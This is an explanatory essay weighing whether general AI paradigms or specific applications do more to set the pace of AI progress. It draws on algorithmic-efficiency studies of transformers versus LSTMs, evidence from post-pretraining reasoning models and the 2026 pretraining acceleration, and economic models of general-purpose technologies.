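# Do research paradigms or specific applications do more to set the pace of AI progress?

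## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) happens at two levels. Researchers develop general methods for building capable software, and companies and public bodies put those methods to particular uses, such as translating documents or driving cars. People who want to influence the field can act at either level. A philanthropist can fund research on a new kind of AI system or a better medical tool that uses an existing kind. A legislature can restrict a technique or a product. Besides affecting its target, any of these actions may speed up or slow down AI as a whole. Some people would welcome that side effect and others fear it, but both need to know how large it is and whether it is larger for methods or for uses.

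Funders already face this choice. In its programme thesis *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, observed that most work on catastrophic AI risk tries to make today's leading models safer without changing their structure. It proposed a programme to build AI differently. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab, works at both levels. Its Open Agency Architecture project assembles AI from bounded, verified components, with human oversight where they connect. Its Talk to the City tool uses existing language models to summarise the views of a large group of people. The institute also promised not to research scaling up the models it applies, so it evidently worries about the side effect too.

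The question also matters to lawmakers. *Chatbots are not AI*, from the Cicero Institute, an American advocacy think tank, warns that rules written with chatbots in mind could slow medicine, industry and logistics, because all of these depend on the same research. It points out that the methods behind AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, led to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and that engineers now teach robots with training techniques from chatbots. These examples don't show how large the slowdown would be, but they do show why a law about one product might affect many other uses of AI.

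### Paradigms, applications and pace

A paradigm is a general way of building AI systems that is shared by many applications. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", which the program applies to reach conclusions. In deep learning, engineers set up a network of millions or billions of adjustable numbers rather than write such rules, and a training procedure tunes the numbers until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples.

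An application is a particular task or product for which people build AI, such as translation or driving. People can use different paradigms for the same application. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that an AI system can base its decisions on logical rules or on a machine-learning model, much as a car can run on a combustion engine or an electric motor. Engineers have built translation software both ways.

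The pace of AI progress is how much general AI capability improves per year. A better translation program does not count as faster progress if nothing outside translation improves. Researchers often express a change in pace as the number of weeks or months by which a milestone moves, such as the day when an AI system can run a month-long software project unaided. The expected date of such a milestone is its timeline, and "shortening timelines" means making that date earlier.

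Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's summary of a large expert review, attributes the pace of AI progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, which would take a machine doing a billion operations a second about three billion years. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and here the word covers both the design of the network and the method of tuning it. A better algorithm gets the same result from less compute. Data is the text, images or recordings the model learns from.

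Pretraining is the first stage of building a modern model, when it learns from a very large general dataset, usually by predicting the next fragment of text. Developers then train it further to make it useful, for instance at answering questions. The transformer is a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word in a passage, it calculates how relevant every other word is and combines their information accordingly. Earlier designs went through the words one by one, but a transformer processes them all in parallel during training, which suits modern chips and lets developers use far more compute and data.

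Large pretrained transformers are the paradigm behind today's chatbots and coding agents. One such model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, so an improvement to the model can reach every use at once. This is the main reason to suspect that paradigms do more to set the pace of progress. It is also reasonable to suspect that applications do more, because they bring in the revenue, the users and much of the practical experience, and without those fewer people would pay to improve the models.

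### Choosing what comes first

The idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive is older than the transformer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent ruin. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reproduces the passage and discusses it line by line. Bostrom argued that a ban on a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably not hold everywhere, and that for the most dangerous technologies a single breach is enough to cause disaster. But people do have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their sequence. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology,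 this would mean developing vaccines and diagnostics well before biological weapons spread.

In a 2022 preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a principle about relative timing and sorted the helpful technologies into three kinds. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, while a defensive technology lowers the risk without modifying it. A substitute offers similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. In AI, a tool that detects machine-made forgeries would be defensive, and a safer paradigm would be a substitute. A substitute only works if it can do the original's job, so whoever backs a safer paradigm has to make it capable, and work meant to improve safety can then also speed up general progress.

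Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies into dangerous and beneficial with much confidence. A missile shield may make a first strike more tempting, even though it looks defensive. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence because he expected it to help with other risks, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone deciding what to fund, but it matters less for the question of pace, which is factual and has the same answer however soon people want AI to arrive.

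In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies Bostrom's idea within AI and divides it in two. *Differential application development* means bringing forward beneficial uses of AI without trying to change the underlying technology. Automated negotiation tools are one candidate. *Differential paradigm development* means helping safer-seeming paradigms advance relative to others. Forethought gives the example of favouring "scaffolded" language-model agents over agents trained end to end. In a scaffolded agent, ordinary software breaks a task into steps and passes written text between calls to the model, so a person can read much of what happens. End-to-end training tunes the whole agent on final results, and the intermediate steps may be much harder to inspect.

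Forethought says very little about which of the two does more to set the overall pace. In a list of reasons for scepticism about backing paradigms, which also includes the cost of competing with rich developers, it says that pushing certain paradigms forward "might have a greater effect on overall AI progress" than work on specific applications. It offers no estimate or model to support this, and the claim is tentative and covers only some paradigms. Forethought lists the effect as a drawback because many of its intended readers would rather not speed up AI in general. It thinks that applications far from core AI research would barely move timelines, but that some others, such as tools for automating research, might. Its remark about paradigms deserves some weight as a considered guess, but it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

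Forethought also concedes that the line between the two strategies is "somewhat blurry". Sometimes an application of one generation of technology becomes the paradigm on which the next generation builds, and sometimes people develop an application in order to advance a particular paradigm. Forethought still expects the two strategies to differ in the typical case, but the overlap makes credit hard to assign. If a product team's work later becomes everyone's foundation, an observer would credit its effect to an application in the first year but to a paradigm ten years later.

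### A different line: methods, applications and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead separate AI methods, applications and adoption. They argue that the three move on different timescales, so methods can improve quickly while the economic and social effects take decades. "Methods" is close to "paradigms" but broader, because it covers every gain in what models can do, including small ones within an existing paradigm.

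Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk on the essay, splits adoption into two parts and gives each of the resulting four stages an example, a measure and some speed limits:

| Stage | Example | Usual measure | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Herding of researchers onto the same ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies (how much better people work with the tool) | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
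| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The measures in the third column do not substitute for each other. A model that passes the bar exam shows progress in methods, but lawyers do not answer bar exam questions at work, so the result is little evidence of whether a legal product is any good. A capability can also be available but little used. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

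Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the pace of AI progress matters so much. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape the outcome after a method exists and need not worry so much about how fast capabilities grow. This is fairly persuasive for effects that depend on adoption by hospitals, courts and offices. It is much less persuasive if the concern is what a developer could do with a very capable model inside the company before any customer adopts it, because the pace of capability growth then matters most.

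Their framework also allows for influence in the reverse direction. Narayanan describes a feedback loop in which adoption limits innovation because AI increasingly has to learn by doing. The example given is self-driving, which took decades. If such loops are common, work on an application could also speed up progress in methods, and the three clocks are less separate than they first appear.

### Three meanings of "matters more"

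Even with perfect evidence, people could disagree about whether paradigms or applications matter more, because "matter more" has several meanings. A funder wants to know the marginal effect, or how much sooner a milestone arrives if someone spends one more dollar. Historians of technology are more likely to ask about removal, or how much later the milestone would have come if the paradigm or application had never existed. A third meaning is duration, or how long a push makes a difference before the rest of the field would have reached the same point anyway. All three concern a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the action, but they can lead to different answers.

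Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI consists of three things. The first is a dominant paradigm on which developers already spend $10 billion a year. The second is a young rival paradigm with a handful of researchers and no products. The third is an application, a coding assistant built on the dominant paradigm. A donor has $10 million to give to one of the three, and a government is considering banning one of them. Both care about a milestone two years away.

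| | An extra $10 million brings the milestone forward by | A complete ban delays the milestone by | The effect of the $10 million lasts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant paradigm | 1 day | 5 years | 4 years |
| Young rival paradigm | 0 days | 0 days | 20 years |
| Coding assistant | 10 days | 2 months | 3 years |

At the margin, another $10 million speeds up progress most if it goes to the application, because the assistant was short of funds and saves many AI researchers some time, while the dominant paradigm already has so much money that the donation would barely affect it. Removing the dominant paradigm, however, would do far more damage than removing either of the others, since everything else depends on it and the field would have to rebuild on another base. The young rival has the most lasting effect. A donation to it does nothing for a milestone two years away, because no product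 uses the method yet. But if we assume that from the fifth year it puts the whole field two days ahead and that this lead persists, those two days are the only effect any of the three possible donations has on a milestone ten years away.

The dominant paradigm can be indispensable even if giving it more money would hardly change anything. People arguing about AI often miss this and assume that because a paradigm is indispensable, more funding for it would make a large difference. Today's chatbots could not exist without some method like the transformer, but a donor can learn almost nothing from that about what additional funding would achieve. Even the effect of removing the transformer is hard to judge, because the delay depends on how soon somebody would have found a replacement.

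Forethought's remark about overall progress concerns pushing paradigms forward, so it is about the margin. Its separate views on duration resemble the last column of the table. It thinks it is hard to give an application a strong and lasting boost, because the market may fill the same gap within a year or two, or new foundations may make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation tools. It sees more scope for lasting change in paradigms, because later builders depend on the foundations available to them. A short boost can still be worth funding if it arrives at a crucial moment. Two funders who accept every number in the table could therefore give their $10 million to different people if one cares about a milestone in 2028 and the other about one in 2040.

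## How much of measured progress comes from a few changes of method?

Language models offer the best evidence about how much paradigms affect pace, because researchers can retrain the old designs and measure how much worse they are. They usually state the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method takes 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the new one takes 10<sup>21</sup>, the gain is 10, and switching methods has the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power.

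The best-known estimate of the total comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of published models and concluded that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The figure is uncertain because newer models tend to be both better designed and bigger, which makes it hard to tell statistically how much of their advantage comes from design. In a 2025 note on selection bias, Whitfill argued that correcting for this might shrink the estimate about tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence in the literature points to fast improvement, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

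The same total gain could come from one or two new paradigms or from thousands of small refinements. To find out which, researchers have to test the components of each method separately.

### What the small changes add up to

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000 figure from its parts. They began with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one modern component of a small transformer at a time with an older alternative and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed level of error on unseen text.

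The team varied routine technical components, including the activation function (a simple calculation inside each layer of the network), the way the model represents word order, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a workable range. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments, and the schedule that sets how large those adjustments are as training proceeds. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the choice among common schedules made almost no difference.

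The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to a transformer, gives a total of 21.7x, but the team measured only 7.9x when they compared a model with all the changes to one with none. This would happen if some of the changes had partly the same effect. For instance, two changes that both make training steadier may help little more together than either does alone. Any estimate that multiplies gains from separate papers could be too high for the same reason.

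Gundlach and colleagues used figures from other people's work for changes they could not easily test themselves. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each piece of text, at a factor of about 2. Better data added a factor of at most 3, and better tokenisers, the software that cuts text into pieces for the model, added about 1.6. Multiplying all of these by 7.9 gives about 76, which is roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

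### An advantage that grows with compute

They propose that most of the gap arises because some methods, which they call scale-dependent improvements, help more as models get larger. A method that halves the compute needed at every model size has a constant gain of 2, but a scale-dependent method might have a gain of 5 in a university laboratory and 500 in a large company.

The team tested the transformer itself as the candidate. Before 2017, the standard design for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads words in order and keeps a running summary. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, tuning both with similar care. They also trained a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components.

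They measured loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Some of that error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and they put this floor at 1.9. In every family of models, the loss above the floor followed the same kind of curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the error. The team found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19% of a modern transformer's remaining avoidable error and about 14% of an LSTM's.

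That small difference compounds as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute shows that, to match the transformer, the LSTM needs a multiple of its compute that grows in proportion to C<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup>, or roughly C<sup>0.39</sup>, where C is the compute spent on the transformer. Each tenfold increase in C raises this multiple by a factor of about 2.4. Within the experiments, the multiple rose from 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. At the compute budgets of 2017, it is about 77, a little above the 60 that Ho and colleagues attributed to the same switch.

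The modern and retro transformers, however, had almost the same α. Six years of refinements to those components somewhat reduced the compute needed to train the transformer, by about the same factor at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, a new way of dividing training compute between model size and text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size. On their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow about equally, which is known as Chinchilla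 scaling. For the same tenfold increase in compute, each would grow by a little over 3 times.

The gain from replacing the older advice grows with the computing budget. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, rebalancing gives a gain of only about 1.2-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They calculated these gains rather than measuring them in experiments. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice until the better advice appeared, but the training recipe for many models is unknown.

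### Where the 88% comes from

Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, rebalancing gives a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else in the reconstruction gives a gain of about 2.6-fold. Allowing for rounding, these multiply to a total gain of 3,360-fold.

Gains that multiply do not divide neatly into shares. Taking away the transformer would remove more than 99% of the 3,360, and taking away the rebalancing would remove 73%, which already adds up to far more than 100%. Logarithms solve this because they turn multiplication into addition:

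| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The top two rows make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues report.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also provides a better reason than convenience for using logarithms. It argues that capability is closer to the logarithm of compute than to compute itself. In its simplified model, halving a system's error rate on a fixed task takes about 90 times more compute. By that rule, a 3,360-fold gain is worth a little under two halvings of the error rate, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the raw number suggests.

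The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. The gap could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation. Even if small changes accounted for all of it, the transformer and the rebalancing would make up 72% of the total instead of 88%, and the transformer alone 59%, so a few changes would still dominate.

The transformer's 72% is a more relevant figure for the share of paradigms than the combined 88%, because rebalancing is a better way to build the same kind of system and only the transformer comes close to a new paradigm. Both figures are shares of efficiency gains, not of all progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the raw compute behind language models grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same decade, which adds 7 to the logarithms in the table. With that growth included, the transformer contributed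 about a quarter of the total, and two thirds came from developers using more compute.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the compute reached about 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times that, and extending a line so far turns a small error in its slope into a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the difference between the two values of α a quarter larger or smaller, with the measured result at 10<sup>16</sup> operations held fixed. The total of 3,360 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case, so their ranking is much more reliable than the total itself.

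A more serious concern is that nobody has spent years learning how to train very large LSTMs. With the right settings, a simple optimiser called SGD can train transformers nearly as well as other optimisers, though researchers long believed it was inherently bad at this. If somebody found similarly good settings for LSTMs, the transformer's advantage would shrink. However, a separate group had already found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs at modelling speech, so the difference is probably not just an accident of this experiment.

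*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic's post on an online forum, lists a dozen or so methods that the team did not test. They come from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, and include finer-grained mixtures of experts and a new optimiser. These models came out after 2023, so they can't change the shares for 2012 to 2023, but they make it risky to assume that small changes will contribute as little in future.

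Small changes can add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. That is an average of just over 4% per improvement, with no new paradigm. The comparison with Gundlach and colleagues is loose because the contest measures minutes on standard hardware, not operations, so it also rewards better use of the chips. The model is also small, so nobody knows how many of the 82 improvements would still help at the scale of a commercial system.

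Better data is a more serious alternative explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they judged the models on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. These tests give noisier results than loss would.

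Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 72%, because the two studies cover different periods. The transformer had already arrived by 2019, so Patel and Han measured progress between changes of paradigm. Together, the studies suggest that the field occasionally makes a large jump and otherwise advances through better data and many modest refinements. Gundlach and colleagues left the effect of better data out of their 3,360 figure because they thought the estimates were too uncertain, so they may well have understated this gradual progress.

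### Why the share does not settle the question

A scale-dependent improvement does little for developers with small compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who stayed at 10<sup>16</sup> operations would have become perhaps 20 times more efficient, less than the 32 times that better hardware alone would provide over ten years. The gains in the thousands went to developers who kept increasing their compute budgets. Notable models used about 4.1 times more compute each year, and this growth widened the transformer's advantage over the LSTM without any new invention.

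The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but the same models have a constant advantage of about 2 times over ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% rate into the future is therefore partly forecasting compute budgets. If spending on compute levelled off, much of this apparent progress in methods would stop too.

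It also makes the study hard to use in an argument about applications. The table above has no row for them because it only divides progress in methods among different methods. It leaves out at least two ways applications can matter. Products help pay for the compute, and the inventors of the transformer were working on translation. So the 72% shows that one change of architecture mattered more than the other changes of method, but it is no evidence that paradigms mattered more than applications.

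A share of measured progress also doesn't show how much later today's models would have arrived without the transformer. The numbers above give a crude estimate of about four years, because an LSTM would need 352 times the compute to match an early transformer at 2023 budgets, and compute budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. This assumes that nobody would have found anything better than a plain LSTM, which is very pessimistic. Researchers have since published improved versions, such as xLSTM, that Gundlach and colleagues deliberately excluded from their baseline. The estimate also assumes that investors would have kept paying for ever larger LSTMs, which is optimistic. If another team would have published something like the transformer in 2018, the true delay might have been a year or less, and the size of the transformer's gain over the LSTM would hardly matter.

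The calculation is even less informative for a funder. The transformer was one success among many proposed architectures, and the figure of 352 doesn't measure the cost of the failures or the chance that the next proposal succeeds. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. They also point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so a funder with a modest budget could pay for such a method and fail to recognise its value.

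### Improvement after pretraining

All of these studies concern pretraining, but much of the improvement since 2023 has come from other sources. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides the clearest evidence. It gives the pretraining results of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured by log-perplexity (another name for loss) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code held back from training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) rose from 37% to 40%.

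After that, very little happened for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling advice, makes a similar point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5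 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

The effect appears in more than one company's models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up after 2023. A separate trend for reasoning models fit the data best, with a one-off jump at the start and growth two to three times faster than for other models. Gundlach and colleagues cite another estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run.

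This is fairly good evidence that a few changes of method account for much of the pace, because it shows another large change that the 3,360 does not include. It is weaker evidence that paradigms set the pace more than applications do, because pretraining uses text of every kind, but reinforcement learning has to use particular tasks. Kaplan's examples include writing code and solving science problems. A company that builds such tasks to sell a better coding assistant is working on a method and an application at the same time.

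### The acceleration of 2026

Pretraining then started to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores, leaving out one internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast. Under a power law like the one above, steady growth in compute would give smaller and smaller improvements, so unless the measurement is misleading, something else must have changed.

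The curve could be partly misleading. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI switched tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the scores may not be adjusted for this. If the new tokeniser packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were. That would make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it would not produce a steep fall two years later. The sample is also entirely code, so if a company trains its models on more and better code, they will improve faster on this measure than at everything else.

 

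Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same sample with the same tokeniser, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far better than GPT-4. So a second developer has made similar progress, although its result is hardly an independent check because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration, if it is real, mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This is the best-informed account available, but it groups research with compute, and we would need to separate them to know how much of the acceleration came from changes of method. OpenAI did not publish each model's training compute or a list of what it changed. Without these, nobody outside the company can calculate a compute-equivalent gain for 2026, or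 tell whether one scale-dependent method was responsible or dozens of small ones.

The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a new model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that was already available. The numbers fit this reasonably well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, OpenAI's best reported score fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is roughly twice the earlier rate, not seven times. Anthropic's models suggest that bigger training runs don't explain all of the progress. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup>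 operations, a level that the largest runs had probably passed a year earlier.

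## What do economic models of innovation predict?

Experiments comparing old and new network designs estimate how much each method contributed to progress, but they leave out applications. Economic models of innovation include both, though most were built for technologies other than AI. Two of these models disagree about whether work on an application helps anyone outside it. In the older model, demand from the users of a shared technology funds improvements to it. In the newer one, basic research produces the broad benefits, and applied work helps almost nobody outside its own industry.

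### A core technology and its users

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995) uses that term for technologies that many sectors use, that keep improving, and that make research in those sectors more productive. Its examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. In American manufacturing, electric motors provided less than 5% of installed horsepower at the start of the twentieth century and more than 80% by 1930. Factories gained from cheaper energy and also from a better layout. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so factory owners had to group the machines around it according to how much power each needed. Small electric motors let them put each machine where the work required it. This redesign was an innovation by the motors' users, and better motors made it more worthwhile.

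If AI is such a technology, large pretrained models are the core, and translation, driving and coding are among the application sectors. In the model, one developer chooses the quality of the core, z, and sells it at a price, w. Companies in each application sector, a, choose the level of their own technology, T<sub>a</sub>. They earn a return π<sub>a</sub> and pay a research cost C<sub>a</sub>, so they pick the T<sub>a</sub> that maximises

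π<sub>a</sub>(w, z, T<sub>a</sub>) − C<sub>a</sub>(T<sub>a</sub>)

The central assumption is that a higher z increases the extra return from raising T<sub>a</sub>. A company that spends a million dollars developing a legal research tool gets little return if the underlying language model often produces fake court cases. With a more reliable model, the same spending might produce a tool that lawyers would pay for. The best T<sub>a</sub> therefore rises with z, and this relationship is the users' response curve.

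The developer has a response curve too. Its profit is the margin per unit times the number of units all sectors buy, minus the cost of research. Companies with better applications buy more of the core, so the developer earns more from each improvement in quality, and its profit-maximizing quality z rises with the level of the applications. A better or cheaper core also enlarges the market by attracting sectors that previously had no use for it.

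A numerical example shows how the two curves interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one application sector and both curves are straight lines:

T = 2 + 0.5z  and  z = 1 + 0.5T

They cross where z is about 2.7 and T about 3.3. If a donor pays for enough core research to raise z by 1 at every level of T, the users respond, the developer responds to the users, and z and T both settle at 4, so the core improves by 1.33. If the donor instead pays to raise T by 1 at every level of z, T settles at about 4.7 and z at 3.3, so the core improves by 0.67.

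More generally, let u be the slope of the users' response and d the slope of the developer's response. A push of size 1 to the core improves the core by 1/(1 − ud), while the same push to the application improves the core by d/(1 − ud). The feedback loop magnifies both effects in the same proportion, so its existence doesn't favor either side. Their relative size depends on d, which is how strongly better applications lead the developer to improve the core. If ten equal sectors share the core and the developer responds to their average, helping only one sector has a tenth of the effect of helping all ten.

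### Too little, too late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mainly wanted to explain why companies would invest less in innovation than is good for society. One reason is that no simple price gives both the developer of a core technology and the companies that use it the right incentive to innovate. If the developer sells the core at cost, users have the right incentive to improve their own products, but the developer earns nothing from improving the core. If it charges more, it takes part of the return on its users' research. A developer that could charge each user exactly what the core was worth to them would have every reason to innovate, but its users would have none. Economists call this a vertical externality because the companies that ignore each other's gains are at different levels of the same supply chain.

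There is also a horizontal externality among the users. When hospitals improve their software and buy more of the core, the developer has more reason to improve the core, which also helps banks and factories. Each sector benefits when the others spend more, but doesn't count the others' gains when it sets its own budget.

One large user can do a lot to improve a technology for other users, as the Defense Department did for American microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s. It wanted components well beyond what anyone could make, paid high prices for them, and took on some of the risk by promising to buy. Private buyers such as IBM and the Bell System, the telephone monopoly, also contributed directly to fundamental advances. In the nineteenth century, railways and steamships had created a similar demand for better materials. In these cases, applications sped up a core technology, but the buyers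 had unusually large budgets and needed something that didn't yet exist. The improvements also had to be useful to others. A company satisfied with today's language models gives their developers revenue but puts much less pressure on them to invent something new.

If the core's developer and the application sectors were each spending what would be best for society, each would prefer to spend a little less. A weaker core makes research on applications less profitable, which shrinks the market for the core, and some sectors drop out altogether. The model may have more than one equilibrium, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that there is too little innovation even in the best one. The proof assumes that a better core is worth at least as much to all its users combined as the extra profit it brings the developer. They find this plausible but do not show that it always holds.

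The "too late" prediction comes from a version of the model in which the developer and the users take turns. Each new generation takes time to develop, and a side that cannot foresee the other's next generation has to plan as if nothing will change, so it invests less at every step. Both sides advance faster when companies share more of their plans. In 1991, computer makers knew roughly what to expect from Intel's next processor, the 586, so they could begin designing machines for it, but they couldn't finish until they had the chip. Intel in turn made other computer parts that earned it no profit as chips, partly to learn what its future processors should include.

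Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also expect a dollar of research on the core to bring much higher total returns than a dollar in any one application sector, because all the users benefit from a better core. They expect the interaction between core and application research to be strongest early in a technology's life and to fade later. They proposed a statistical test but did not carry it out. Their prediction about returns favours paradigms, but it is about economic returns, not the pace of the core technology itself. If better language models let hospitals save money, all the savings count towards the return, even if AI advances no faster as a result.

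### Does AI fit the model?

Economists lean towards seeing AI as a general-purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI is one and that it also makes research and development more efficient. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, assume for the sake of argument that AI is one. They point to a rapid rise in AI patents since 2010 and to innovation both in the industries that produce AI and in those that use it. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop between the two groups of industries, but also with progress in the industries that produce AI causing innovation everywhere else.

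The loop may also be slow. Companies usually have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, a process economists call co-invention. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Costs fell only after several years, and only where hospitals could hire enough people with the right skills. Six years after adoption, hospitals without a large local pool of such workers had much higher costs and little benefit. If most sectors take as long to benefit from AI, their demand will do little to speed up progress towards a milestone two years away.

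In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) observes that the early commercial applications of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and argues that AI would need further innovations to become general-purpose across many commercial sectors. Profits from a narrow application can fund research on the core technology, but the people who build the application may learn little that others can use.

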